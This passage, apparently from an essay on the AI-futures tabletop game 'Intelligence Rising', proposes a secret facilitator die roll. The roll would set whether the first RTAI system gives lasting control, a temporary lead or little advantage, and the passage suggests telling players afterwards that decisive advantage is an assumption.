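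Intelligence Rising could represent that uncertainty with one extra die roll. Before play, the facilitator would roll in secret to determine whether the first RTAI system brings lasting control, a temporary lead or hardly any advantage, and players would have to decide how much to risk without knowing the result. Organisers who keep the present rules could tell players afterwards that the decisive advantage is an assumption, as the game's designers already did for the speed of AI progress.
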